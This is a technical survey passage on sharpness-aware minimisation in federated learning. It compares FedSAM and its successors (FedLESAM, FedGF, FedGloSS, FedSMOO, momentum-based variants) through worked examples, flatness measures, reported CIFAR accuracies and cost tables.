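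Separate evidence suggests that averaging harmed the real network. Caldarola and colleagues plotted test error on a surface through three clients' models. At α = 0 the models lay in regions of very high error, while at α = 1000 a region of low error connected them. They concluded that at α = 0 FedAvg averages models that are too far apart. This evidence concerns the height of the error surface more than its curvature.

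### One perturbation for all clients, or one for each

Even if all clients stayed at the same weights, flattening their separate losses would not be the same as flattening the average loss. Sun and Tao distinguish two objectives:

shared: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of Σ_k p_k L_k(w + ε)

separate: Σ_k p_k · max over ‖ε_k‖ ≤ ρ of L_k(w + ε_k)

Here p_k is client k's weight in the average. SAM would minimise the shared objective on pooled data, and the separate objective is FedSAM's. The separate objective is never smaller, because it allows a different perturbation for each client but does not require them to differ. The two are equal exactly when a single perturbation is the worst for every client.

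Sun and Tao illustrate the difference between shared and separate perturbations with two equally weighted clients whose losses are (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2. At w = 0, a shared perturbation ε gives an average loss of (1 + ε²)/2, so the shared objective is (1 + ρ²)/2. With separate perturbations, the first client moves to −ρ and the second to +ρ. Each then has a loss of (1 + ρ)²/2, so the average loss exceeds the shared objective by ρ.

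For ρ = 0.05, the worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss of 0.5 by 0.00125 when the clients share one perturbation and by 0.05125 when each has its own. The curvature is the same in both calculations, so almost all of the larger increase comes from the slope of the clients' losses.

For general losses, the gap is approximately

ρ · (Σ_k p_k ‖∇L_k(w)‖ − ‖∇L(w)‖)

with an error of at most Cρ², where C limits how fast the clients' gradients can change. This is ρ times the difference between the average length of the clients' gradients and the length of their average. If all the gradients point the same way, it is zero. For the gradients (3, 4) and (−3, 4) from the FedSAM example, the lengths are 5 and 5, the average gradient (0, 4) has length 4, and the gap is about 0.05 × (5 − 4) = 0.05.

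The gap matters most where the clients' gradients cancel, as they do at any minimum of the average loss, where training is supposed to end. There the shared objective depends mainly on curvature, but the separate objective also contains ρ times the average length of the clients' gradients, which can be long when the data are heterogeneous. FedSAM's objective then penalises disagreement between clients as well as sharpness.

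A large gap doesn't necessarily lead to a different model. Sun and Tao describe the gap as a change of criterion, and in their example both objectives have their minimum at w = 0.

The minimum can move when the clients' curvatures differ. For the earlier clients with losses w²/2 and 9(w − 1)²/2, the average loss and the shared objective are both lowest at w = 0.9. The separate objective is lowest at 0.9 + 0.8ρ, or 0.94 for ρ = 0.05, which is closer to the optimum of the client with the higher curvature. Because the average loss has a curvature of 5 at every w, this move slightly raises the loss without making the model flatter.

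The appropriate objective depends on how people will use the model. The shared perturbation is suitable if everyone uses the same weights, but separate perturbations make more sense if each client will alter the model in its own way.

### Three measures of the mismatch

Lee and Yoon (2024), in *Rethinking the Flat Minima Searching in Federated Learning*, compared the sharpness of the shared model with the average sharpness of the client models. They call the difference flatness discrepancy:

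Δ_F = | S(w) − Σ_k p_k S_k(w_k) |

S(w) is the sharpness of the average loss at the shared weights, and S_k(w_k) is the sharpness of client k's loss at that client's weights. Discrepancy is zero whenever the two terms are equal, even if every model is very sharp. Because it is an absolute value, it also doesn't show which side is sharper. If all clients are still at the shared weights, discrepancy equals the gap between Sun and Tao's two objectives and the shared model is the flatter side, so a high discrepancy doesn't imply a sharp shared model.

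Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Local and Global Flatness for Federated Learning*, proposed flatness distance:

Δ_D = (1/N) Σ_k E‖w_k − w̄‖²

where w̄ is the average of the N client models and E is the expected value over the randomness in training. They argue that a small distance means the clients' flat regions lie close together, which should make the shared model flatter. But the formula contains no loss at all. Multiplying every client's loss by ten would leave all the minima where they were and make every curvature ten times larger, while the distance between fully trained clients would stay the same. Flatness distance is really a measure of client drift.

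Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FedVSSAM*, evaluated every client's loss at the shared weights. They take one SAM step uphill for each client and record the rise in loss:

s_k = L_k(w + ρ g_k/‖g_k‖) − L_k(w)

where g_k is a gradient from one batch of the client's data. Flatness incompatibility is the variance of these values across clients:

Δ_FI = (1/N) Σ_k (s_k − s̄)²

where s̄ is their mean. If all clients are equally sharp, the variance is zero, whether or not their uphill directions agree. Xiao and colleagues treat s̄ as the global counterpart of s_k, but it is an average of client sharpness, not the sharpness of the average loss. In Sun and Tao's example those are 0.05125 and 0.00125.

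The three measures can disagree completely. The table applies them to pairs of equally weighted clients, with ρ = 0.05 and exact gradients.

| Clients' losses | Client models | Shared model | Discrepancy | Distance | Incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2 | both at 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w²/2 and 9w²/2 | both at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

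The top two rows could be the start and end of local training in a single round. The shared model and its sharpness are the same in both rows, but discrepancy falls to zero and distance rises from zero to 1. In the bottom row, the clients have the same optimum and the same worst perturbation, so FedSAM's objective equals the shared one. Incompatibility is positive there only because one loss is nine times as steep as the other.

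Sun and Tao also changed the distance between models while keeping the data split fixed. They used FedInit, which starts each client's local training at w + β(w − h_k), where h_k is the model that client last returned. They measured the mean squared distance between the shared model and each client's latest model, which is close to flatness distance. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, raising β from 0 to 0.10 reduced the distance from 0.855 to 0.760 and raised accuracy from 72.53% to 75.95%. Setting β to −0.10 also reduced the distance, to 0.815, but accuracy fell to 67.47%. With β = 0.05, the distance was nearly the same, at 0.823, but accuracy was 74.65%. Bringing the models closer together is evidently not enough to improve the shared one.

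### Batches that disagree within one client

Perturbations can also differ between clients when all clients have identical data, because SAM computes each one from a small batch. Xiao and colleagues count this as a source of mismatch alongside data heterogeneity. They call a perturbation a "friendly adversary" if it raises the loss on the batch used to compute it but lowers the loss on another batch.

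If g and g′ are the gradients on two batches, a step of length ρ along g changes the loss on the other batch by about

ρ (g′ · g)/‖g‖

To first order, SAM's step on one batch lowers the loss on another when the two batches' gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. For example, if the gradients are g = (3, 4) on the first batch and g′ = (−4, 1) on the second, and ρ = 0.05, the step is (0.03, 0.04). It raises the first batch's loss by about 0.25 and lowers the second's by about 0.08. The step is then a poor guide to the worst perturbation for the client's whole dataset.

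Xiao and colleagues proved an upper bound on expected incompatibility that grows with both sources. Its main term is 3ρ² times the average over clients of ‖δ_k‖² + 4‖ζ_k‖², where δ_k is the difference between the client's full gradient and the global gradient, and ζ_k is the difference between a batch gradient and the client's full gradient. The factor of 4 comes from the proof and is not evidence that batch noise matters four times as much. The bound can also be far above the actual value. For Sun and Tao's two clients at w = 0, with exact gradients, the bound is about 0.0075, while the incompatibility is zero.

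Foret and colleagues got better results when they used separate perturbations for parts of a batch, which suggests that disagreement between perturbations need not be harmful. But those parts came from a single distribution, so the benefit may not carry over to clients with very different data.

The measurements in *FedVSSAM* don't show whether lower incompatibility helps. Xiao and colleagues tracked incompatibility for their own method on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and report that it became low as training progressed, but they give no comparable curve for FedSAM. They also departed from their definition by replacing each client's gradient in s_k with the mixed direction that FedVSSAM uses, which at α = 0.1 puts a weight of 0.9 on a direction common to all clients. Incompatibility should also fall over time in any method that converges, because the clients' gradients usually become shorter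 and the s_k values shrink with them.

### Mismatch and accuracy as heterogeneity changes

The main evidence that mismatch hurts accuracy comes from experiments that vary α. Lee and Yoon trained FedSAM on CIFAR-100 with five of 100 clients per round. As α fell from 10 to 0.005 and then 0, the discrepancy rose from 0.04 to 0.15 and 0.33, and accuracy fell from 54.06% to 42.28% and 29.43%. Liu and colleagues, using a ResNet-18, likewise found that as α fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.1, flatness distance and the sharpness of the shared model rose, while FedSAM's accuracy fell from 47.83% to 46.02% and 40.18%.

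In the later paper that introduced FedGloSS, Caldarola and colleagues compared the loss surfaces of shared models trained with FedAvg and FedSAM on CIFAR-10 (α = 0 and 0.05) and CIFAR-100 (α = 0 and 0.5). FedSAM's surfaces were sharper at the smaller α, and sharper on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. They concluded that flat minima at the clients do not guarantee a flat minimum in the shared model, especially on harder tasks.

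These results can't show that the mismatch between sharpness at the clients and in the shared model lowers accuracy, because changing α has other effects too. A smaller α gives each client fewer classes, increases client drift, slows convergence and makes the model forget classes between rounds. Any of these could both lower accuracy and increase the mismatch, so mismatch and accuracy would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

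Most of FedSAM's decline in accuracy is a general effect of heterogeneity on federated training, since FedAvg, which does not try to find flat minima, declines by a similar amount. In Lee and Yoon's experiments, FedAvg lost 21.1 points of accuracy between α = 10 and α = 0, and FedSAM lost 24.6. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, FedAvg lost 8.4 points between α = 0.6 and α = 0.1, and FedSAM lost 7.7.

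If mismatch prevents SAM from working, FedSAM's advantage over FedAvg should shrink as mismatch grows. In Lee and Yoon's results the advantage was 3.7 points at α = 10, 4.1 at α = 0.005 and 0.1 at α = 0. The discrepancy nearly quadrupled between α = 10 and α = 0.005, but the advantage did not shrink. There may be a threshold beyond which SAM on the clients stops helping, but three values of α are too few to tell.

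Curvature gives better support for the claim that heterogeneity weakens SAM's effect on the shared model. Here each FedSAM model has a FedAvg model trained on the same split as its baseline:

| Study | Split | λmax, FedAvg | λmax, FedSAM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldarola and colleagues | α = 0 | 93.5 | 70.3 | 25% |
| Caldarola and colleagues | α = 1000 | 106.1 | 51.3 | 52% |
| Lee and Yoon | α = 0 | 81.6 | 43.3 | 47% |
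| Lee and Yoon | α = 10 | 103.2 | 25.4 | 75% |

In both studies, using SAM on the clients made the shared model flatter, but by a smaller proportion when each client had data from only one class. Local flatness seems to carry over partially to the shared model.

Lee and Yoon's contour plots for FedSAM at α = 0 suggest that curvature may not be the main problem in that setting. The contour values run from 0.0008 to 6.05 around a client's model on its own loss, and from 2.71 to 3.06 around the shared model on the average loss. If both plots cover the same range of weights, the shared model's surface is gentler in the plotted directions, but its loss is very high, given that guessing uniformly among 100 classes gives about 4.6. The paper that introduced FedSWA also describes FedSAM's surface as flat but high.

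Comparing methods at a fixed α avoids much of the confounding, and in these comparisons discrepancy is only weakly linked to accuracy. At α = 0 with five clients taking part, MoFedSAM had a discrepancy of 0.13 and a λmax of 15.1, against 0.39 and 81.6 for FedAvg, but their accuracies were almost the same, at 29.02% and 29.35%. Two other methods had about the same discrepancy as MoFedSAM but were more accurate. FedSMOO, at 0.12, reached 35.35%, and Lee and Yoon's own FedGF, at 0.13, reached 45.37%. Lee and Yoon suggest that MoFedSAM's momentum fluctuates too much with only five clients. With twenty, MoFedSAM reached 41.26%.

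## Methods that aim at flatness of the shared model

In FedSAM, clients step uphill on their own losses, and these steps can cancel out. For example, suppose two equally weighted clients, A with loss (w − 1)²/2 and B with loss (w + 1)²/2, start from a shared weight of w = 0.2 and take uphill steps of length ρ = 0.1. Their gradients are −0.8 and 1.2, so A steps to 0.1 and B to 0.3. The gradients there are −0.9 and 1.3, which average to 0.2, the same as the original gradients. The shared model therefore moves as it would have without SAM, even though both clients computed an extra gradient.

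If both clients instead step uphill on the average loss, they both move to 0.3, where their gradients are −0.7 and 1.3. The average gradient is 0.3, which is 0.1 more than before the step. This increase equals ρ times the curvature of the average loss, and the curvature here is 1.

The same thing happens with many weights. A client that steps by ε_k gets a gradient of about g_k + H_k ε_k, where g_k and H_k are the gradient and Hessian of its own loss. Averaged over clients with weights p_k, this is

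g + Σ_k p_k H_k ε_k

where g is the gradient of the average loss. If all clients use the same ε, the sum is Hε, with H the Hessian of the average loss, which is what SAM would compute on pooled data. If each client has its own ε_k, the curvature terms can cancel, as they did for A and B.

In practice, no client knows the global gradient. Client A computes −0.8 from its own data when the average is +0.2, so its gradient has the wrong sign. Exchanging gradients before every local step would solve this, but would remove the reason for taking several local steps. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, mostly from information the server already has. *Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* (2026) instead proposes guiding SAM with synthetic data.

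### Past server updates

The difference w_{t−1} − w_t points from the current shared model back to the previous one, which should be roughly uphill on the average loss. Three methods from 2024 use this difference as the direction of SAM's uphill step.

FedLESAM, by Fan and colleagues, is the cheapest. Each client computes

ε = ρ (w_old − w_t) / ‖w_old − w_t‖

and then takes all its local steps as w_k ← w_k − η∇L_k(w_k + ε). Here w_old is the shared model that the client received the last time it took part. The client already has both models, so it needs no extra communication and only one gradient per step. If the shared weight in the example has just fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, both clients step to 0.3 and the average gradient is 0.3, as it should be.

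FedLESAM's estimate of the uphill direction can also be wrong. For example, the shared weight might jump from 0.3 to −0.1, past the minimum of the average loss at 0. Uphill is then towards more negative values, but FedLESAM's step moves the weight to 0, where the average gradient is zero. The estimate is least reliable when the model moves back and forth around a minimum, which is also where curvature matters most for SAM.

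Client drift can also reverse FedLESAM's estimate of the uphill direction. For the earlier clients with losses w²/2 and 9(w − 1)²/2, full local training always brings the shared weight to 0.5. If the previous shared weight was 0.7, FedLESAM treats larger values of w as uphill. But the average loss is lowest at 0.9, so at 0.5 larger values are downhill. Fan and colleagues therefore also combined FedLESAM with the drift corrections of SCAFFOLD (FedLESAM-S) and FedDyn (FedLESAM-D). FedDyn adds a correction term to each client's loss.

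Partial participation makes the perturbation direction stale. With 10 of 100 clients per round, a client takes part about once every ten rounds, so w_old − w_t covers about ten server updates. This averages out some noise, but the clients in a round have different values of w_old, so they no longer share one perturbation. In a client's first round, the perturbation points from the current weights towards zero and is unrelated to the loss, because Fan and colleagues initialise w_old at zero. After ten rounds, about 35% of clients still haven't taken part.

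Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 800 rounds with 10 of 100 clients per round and α = 0.1. FedLESAM performed slightly better than FedSAM with half as many gradients, and the larger gains came with SCAFFOLD's correction:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.00% | 42.64% |
| FedSAM | 76.86% | 43.43% |
| FedLESAM | 76.93% | 44.48% |
| SCAFFOLD | 78.57% | 44.41% |
| FedLESAM-S | 79.52% | 48.07% |

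They also tracked global sharpness during training on the same CIFAR-10 split. FedLESAM had lower sharpness than FedSAM, MoFedSAM, FedGAMMA and FedSMOO, but the last three were 1.8 to 3.9 points more accurate than FedLESAM. Those three also correct the clients' descent steps, which plain FedLESAM does not, and this correction seems to have mattered more than the difference in sharpness.

Lee and Yoon designed FedGF to mix a local and a global perturbation. The client computes two perturbed models:

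local: w_k + ρ g_k/‖g_k‖

global: w_t + ρ Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = w_{t−1} − w_t

The client then evaluates its gradient at c times the global model plus (1 − c) times the local one, and applies that gradient to w_k. When c = 0, this is FedSAM. The server sends Δ in every round, so all clients have the same, recent direction, unlike in FedLESAM.

The coefficient c depends on how far the clients have moved from the shared model. In each round the server computes the mean squared distance between the shared model and the returned models, and c is the fraction of the last W rounds in which this distance exceeded a threshold. If seven of the last ten rounds exceeded the threshold, c is 0.7. Lee and Yoon found that c stayed at 0 when clients had similar data and rose to 1 under strong heterogeneity.

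At c = 1, every FedGF client computes all its local gradients at the global perturbed model. This model is centred on w_t and doesn't depend on w_k, so it stays fixed however far the client's own model moves. Averaging the clients' updates then gives one large gradient step on the average loss of the participating clients, which eliminates client drift within the round. For the two clients with optima at 0 and 1, FedAvg stays at 0.5, while FedGF with c = 1 and a small learning rate would get to within about ρ of the correct value, 0.9.

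On CIFAR-100 with α = 0, five of 100 clients per round and 20,000 rounds, FedGF reached 45.37% accuracy, against 29.43% for FedSAM. Fixing c at 1 throughout gave almost the same result, 44.39%. The sixteen-point gain over FedSAM may come from flatness, from the absence of drift, or from both. With α = 10, where c stayed at 0, FedGF and FedSAM had nearly equal accuracy, at 54.16% and 54.06%.

The flatness measurements don't settle whether flatness explains FedGF's accuracy. At α = 0, the shared model's λmax was 14.1 with FedGF, far below its value with FedSAM. But λmax was almost as low with MoFedSAM, which was no more accurate than FedAvg, so a low λmax isn't enough to produce FedGF's accuracy. Lee and Yoon also used a low-pass-filter measure, which averages the loss over random changes to the weights. It was 1.36 for FedGF and 2.67 for FedSAM, but it falls whenever the loss falls, even if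 the surface is no flatter.

Their contour plots suggest that this is largely what happened. The contour values around FedGF's shared model run from 1.65 to 2.00, and those around FedSAM's have the same span of 0.35. If the plots cover equally large regions of weights, FedGF's surface is about one unit lower than FedSAM's but rises by the same amount.

FedGloSS moves SAM to the server. Done exactly, this would take two exchanges per round: one to find the uphill direction, and another in which the same clients train from the perturbed model. In the paper that introduced FedGloSS, Caldarola and colleagues avoid the first exchange by reusing the pseudo-gradient from the previous round, Δ̃_{t−1}. The server sends out

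w̃_t = w_t + ρ Δ̃_{t−1}/‖Δ̃_{t−1}‖

Every client in the round trains from the same perturbed model w̃_t and can use any optimiser. The server computes the new pseudo-gradient Δ̃_t as w̃_t minus the average of the returned models and applies it to the unperturbed model w_t. The messages are no larger than in FedAvg.

With a server learning rate of 1, the update simplifies. If v_t is the average of the returned models and ε is the perturbation, then

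w_{t+1} = w_t − (w_t + ε − v_t) = v_t − ε

Since ε points back along the previous update, subtracting it pushes the average forward by ρ in the direction the model was already moving. If clients take one step each, this is exactly a SAM step with ε as its perturbation. If they train to completion and reach the same optimum from any starting point, v_t no longer depends on ε, and only the forward push is left. With many local steps, FedGloSS may therefore behave more like momentum than like SAM. (Caldarola and colleagues also add variables that push the client models and the shared model towards agreement, which this calculation leaves out.)

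They measured λmax for client models after local training, both on the client's own data and on the data of all clients. These are the ranges over five clients at α = 0:

| Dataset and method | λmax on all data | λmax on the client's own data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 237.0–273.6 | 9.1–483.5 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSAM | 16.5–36.4 | 28.8–106.4 |
| CIFAR-10, FedGloSS | 3.9–4.3 | 84.8–207.8 |
| CIFAR-100, FedAvg | 215.2–300.1 | 37.9–613.3 |
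| CIFAR-100, FedSAM | 129.3–238.5 | 0.1–15.3 |
| CIFAR-100, FedGloSS | 19.6–49.6 | 28.3–392.4 |

Before averaging, FedGloSS's client models are much flatter than FedSAM's on the combined data but sharper on the clients' own data. This is direct evidence that a method can flatten models for the combined loss without flattening them for each client's loss. However, these figures don't measure the sharpness of the shared model.

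FedGloSS's direction is only one round old but depends on very few clients. With one class per client and five of 100 clients sampled per round, the last pseudo-gradient reflects at most five classes. About 77% of the time, none of those five clients takes part in the next round, so the new clients start from a point that the server perturbed for different classes.

### Correction variables

FedSMOO, from 2023, keeps the clients' own uphill steps but gradually corrects them until they match. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard method for finding a common solution to separate optimisation problems. Each client stores a vector called a multiplier, which records its past differences from the common value.

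Sun and Tao give the rule as follows. The server sends a reference perturbation ε_t, and client k, with gradient g_k and multiplier μ_k, computes

v = a(g_k − μ_k) − ε_t

ε_k = ρ v/‖v‖

μ_k ← μ_k + (ε_k − ε_t)/a

where a is a positive constant. The multiplier stops changing only when ε_k equals ε_t. The server forms the next reference by averaging aμ_k − ε_k over the returning clients and rescaling the result to length ρ.

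Client A from the opening example has a gradient of −0.8. Suppose that a = 1, μ starts at zero, and the reference is the correct shared step, +0.1. At first v = −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9, so A steps by −0.1, the wrong way, and its multiplier μ becomes −0.2. If the gradient stays the same, v rises by 0.2 at each step and reaches +0.1 on the sixth. A then steps by +0.1, in agreement with the reference, and μ settles at −1.0. Client B agrees with the reference from the start because its gradient already points the right way.

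Sun and Tao also show that, for a fixed model, replacing the shared perturbation with a local one changes the client's gradient by at most C‖ε_k − ε_t‖, where C limits how fast the gradient can change. For client A the bound is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which equals the actual change, from −0.7 to −0.9.

FedSMOO also uses FedDyn's correction of the client models, so its results reflect both changes. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1 and 10 of 100 clients per round, Fan and colleagues report accuracies of 46.48% for FedSMOO, 42.50% for FedDyn, 43.43% for FedSAM and 42.64% for FedAvg. MoFedSAM was 1.6 points behind FedSMOO in that setting, but half a point ahead at α = 0.6.

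Lee and Yoon ran FedSMOO without FedDyn's correction, which better isolates the effect of the perturbation multipliers. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0 with five clients per round, λmax was 43.3 with FedSAM and 25.8 with FedSMOO, and accuracy was about six points higher with FedSMOO. Correcting only the perturbation therefore helped, though much less than FedGF did.

The multipliers only work if clients take part in training more than once. In the example, client A took five steps in the wrong direction before its perturbation agreed with the reference, and its gradient will have changed by the time it next takes part. A phone that joins training once starts with a multiplier of zero and never uses the one it builds up.

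Lee and Yoon's results don't show that multipliers are especially sensitive to participation. When the number of clients per round dropped from twenty to five, FedSMOO's accuracy fell from 40.82% to 35.35%, which led them to suspect that it struggles to find a good correction when few clients take part. But FedSAM, which has no multipliers, fell by more, from 36.88% to 29.43%.

Stale multipliers do seem to matter when correcting client models. In Sun and Tao's A-FedPD, the server also updates the multipliers of absent clients, using the average model of the clients that took part. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, A-FedPD reached 81.05%, against 79.44% for FedDyn. FedSMOO's perturbation multipliers could go stale in the same way, so a similar fix might help there.

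FedGAMMA, also from 2023, adds SCAFFOLD's correction to FedSAM. It corrects the descent step but still uses the client's own gradient for the uphill step, so A and B in the opening example would still step uphill in opposite directions. SCAFFOLD's corrections add up to zero when all clients take part and their stored values are up to date, so the average would still be 0.2. FedGAMMA can reduce drift, but it doesn't address the cancelling perturbations. In Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment at α = 0.1, it reached 46.39%, two points above SCAFFOLD. In Lee and Yoon's harder setting, with one class per client, it failed to train on CIFAR-100.

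### Momentum

When few clients take part, the latest update is a noisy estimate of the global gradient. Momentum reduces the noise by adding up past updates with weights that shrink over time. With a decay factor of 0.85 per round, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7, so with ten clients per round, momentum has the total weight of about 67 client updates instead of 10. However, it responds more slowly when the gradient changes.

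The methods differ in where they use momentum:

| Method | Uphill step | Descent step on the client | Server step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoFedSAM (2022) | Client's own gradient | Client's gradient mixed with the last global update | Average of client updates |
| FedNSAM (2025) | Reverse of the server's momentum | Client's gradient, evaluated ahead of the current weights | Momentum |
| FedVSSAM (2026) | Client's gradient mixed with the server's direction | Same mixture, with the perturbed gradient | Momentum |

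MoFedSAM, which Qu and colleagues introduced together with FedSAM, changes only the descent step. If γ is the weight on the client's own gradient, the client moves along

γ∇L_k(w_k + ε_k) + (1 − γ)Δ/(ηK)

where Δ is the last pseudo-gradient, K the number of local steps and η the local learning rate. Dividing by ηK brings Δ to the scale of a single gradient. This pulls the clients in a common direction, but ε_k still comes from local data. In the opening example the perturbed gradients still average 0.2, so the method gets no curvature information from them.

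FedVSSAM, by Xiao and colleagues, also mixes the common direction into the uphill step. The server keeps a direction h and sends it out with the model. On each local step, the client computes

uphill: w̃_k = w_k + ρ u/‖u‖, with u = (1 − γ)h + γ∇L_k(w_k)

descent: w_k ← w_k − η[(1 − γ)h + γ∇L_k(w̃_k)]

The server then averages the descent directions over clients and steps, mixes the result into h, and moves the shared model along the new h.

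In the opening example, suppose h equals the true global gradient, 0.2, and γ = 0.1. Client A's uphill direction is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.10, and client B's is 0.30. Both are positive, so the clients both step to 0.3. Any γ below 0.2 would correct A's sign. The average descent direction is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the small γ that makes the clients agree also lets only a tenth of the curvature effect appear immediately. If the shared weight stayed at 0.2, h would gradually rise to 0.3 and the full effect would appear.

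Xiao and colleagues trained for 800 rounds with 10 of 100 clients per round, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a WRN-28-4, another residual network, on CIFAR-100:

| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.57% | 36.76% | 46.52% |
| SCAFFOLD | 75.81% | 50.59% | 59.96% |
| FedSAM | 74.06% | 43.50% | 52.22% |
| FedSMOO | 78.85% | 49.12% | 56.87% |
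| MoFedSAM | 78.94% | 49.69% | 47.14% |
| FedVSSAM | 79.57% | 51.22% | 58.78% |

FedVSSAM improved on FedSAM by 5.5 to 7.7 points, but it beat the best older method by only 0.6 points in both α = 0.1 columns. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.5, SCAFFOLD, which doesn't use SAM, beat FedVSSAM by more than a point. I expect most of FedVSSAM's gain over FedSAM comes from controlling drift, since SCAFFOLD gets a similar gain on CIFAR-100 that way.

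FedACG, which uses momentum without SAM, was also faster early on. Its server moves the model ahead along its momentum before sending it out. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, FedACG reached 40% accuracy in 161 rounds, while FedVSSAM took 328, but FedACG's final accuracy was lower, at 46.30%.

FedNSAM, which Liu and colleagues introduced alongside flatness distance, takes both of its extra steps from momentum. The server adds up the clients' average movements in m and moves the shared model by m. Clients then evaluate their gradients at

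w_k + λm − ρ m/‖m‖

and apply them to w_k. The term λm is Nesterov momentum, an established technique that computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to take the model. The last term is SAM's uphill step, with −m as the estimate of uphill. Clients don't need a gradient to find it, so each local step takes only one.

These two terms point in opposite directions along the same line, so together they move the model forward by λ‖m‖ − ρ. With the paper's settings, λ = 0.85 and ρ = 0.1, they cancel when ‖m‖ is about 0.118. If the shared weight in the opening example is 0.2, the clients evaluate their gradients at 0.2575 when m = −0.05, which is uphill, as in SAM, and at 0.045 when m = −0.3, which is downhill.

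A network with millions of weights probably moves further than 0.118 in most rounds. If so, FedNSAM's lookahead step is slightly shorter than that of ordinary Nesterov momentum for much of training, and the method resembles SAM only once the updates become short. A good result for FedNSAM is therefore weak evidence that SAM's uphill step helps.

Its results are good. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 clients per round and α = 0.1, FedNSAM reached 58.53% after 1,000 rounds, against 53.56% for FedACG, 51.59% for MoFedSAM, 45.81% for FedAvg and 40.18% for FedSAM. Liu and colleagues' plots also show lower global sharpness for FedNSAM than for FedSAM. They varied participation at α = 0.6:

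| Method | 2 clients per round | 5 clients per round | 10 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.61% | 51.53% | 54.25% |
| FedAvg with server momentum | 15.72% | 46.63% | 60.91% |
| FedSAM | 49.02% | 48.53% | 47.83% |
| FedLESAM | 54.21% | 54.22% | 52.11% |
| MoFedSAM | 44.22% | 60.64% | 60.15% |
| FedACG | 54.01% | 61.94% | 61.92% |
| FedNSAM | 56.92% | 62.21% | 66.04% |

Momentum is much less effective with two clients per round. Plain server momentum collapses, MoFedSAM falls below FedAvg, and FedNSAM's lead over FedAvg shrinks from 11.8 points to 5.3. FedLESAM, whose directions cover many rounds for a client that rarely takes part, hardly changes. With five clients per round, FedNSAM is only 0.3 points ahead of FedACG, which doesn't use SAM.

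The gains were also smaller for larger networks pretrained on another dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, with α = 0.1 and 5% of clients participating in each round, FedNSAM reached 71.23% accuracy with ViT-Base, an image transformer, against 70.22% for FedACG. With Swin-Small, another transformer, it reached 70.12%, against 69.80% for FedAvg.

FedWMSAM (2025) also takes its uphill direction from the server's momentum. By design, it gives more weight to momentum early in training and more to SAM later. FedNSAM's formula produces a similar shift as a side effect of the updates getting shorter.

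### The averaged trajectory of global models

A method can also estimate sharpness by comparing models from different points in training, without taking an uphill step. SAF, a method for ordinary training mentioned by Caldarola and colleagues, replaces SAM's sharpness estimate with one based on the trajectory of the weights. FedGMT (2025) applies this idea to the sequence of global models. The server keeps a running average of these models, and each client's training loss includes a penalty for predictions that differ from the averaged model's.

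A model with one weight, w, shows why such a penalty relates to curvature. Let the output be √h · w and the loss half the squared output, or hw²/2, so that the curvature is h. If the current and averaged models are a distance d apart, the penalty is half the squared difference between their outputs, or hd²/2. For d = 0.1, this is 0.05 when h = 10 and 0.005 when h = 1, so the penalty is ten times as large at the sharper minimum. The client can compute it with one gradient per step and the averaged model's predictions.

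The trajectory contains information only about directions in which the shared model has moved, so a steep direction it has not moved in adds nothing to the penalty. The average also lags behind the current model and can be a poor guide early in training. This matters more in FedGMT than in SWA, because FedGMT's average influences how clients train.

The penalty also pulls every client's predictions towards those of the same model, which should reduce client drift and the forgetting of classes between rounds. It would do this even if the averaged model were no flatter than the current one, so this effect is hard to separate from that of flatness.

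### Computation, communication and storage

The methods place their costs in different places. In this table, a vector is a list of numbers as long as the model's weights:

| Method | Gradients per local step | Vectors to each client | Vectors back to the server | Extra state kept between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| FedSAM | 2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| FedLESAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | Client: last shared model received |
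| FedGF | 2 | 2 | 1 | Server: previous model |
| FedGloSS | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | Server: last pseudo-gradient; also ADMM variables |
| FedSMOO | 2 | 2 | 2 | Client: two multipliers; server: reference perturbation |
| FedGAMMA | 2 | 2 | 2 | Client and server: SCAFFOLD corrections |
| MoFedSAM | 2 | 2 | 1 | Server: last update |
| FedNSAM | 1 | 2 | 1 | Server: momentum |
| FedVSSAM | 2 | 2 | 1 | Server: common direction |

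FedGloSS needs one gradient if clients use SGD and two if they use SAM. FedGF could use just one when c = 1, because the local perturbation then has no effect. Liu and colleagues list FedNSAM's communication as equal to FedAvg's, but a client that missed the previous round can't compute m from the new model alone, so the table counts m as a second vector.

An extra vector matters more when clients upload it than when they download it. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or 45 MB at four bytes each. At the upload speed of 1 MB/s that McMahan and colleagues assumed, FedSMOO's second vector adds about 45 seconds per client per round. FedNSAM and FedVSSAM avoid this delay by sending their extra vector only from the server to the clients.

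Unlike other overheads, storage on the clients assumes that the same clients return. This assumption is reasonable for a group of hospitals but much less so for millions of phones. FedLESAM, FedSMOO and FedGAMMA depend on client storage, while the momentum methods keep their extra state on the server and can handle a new client like any other.

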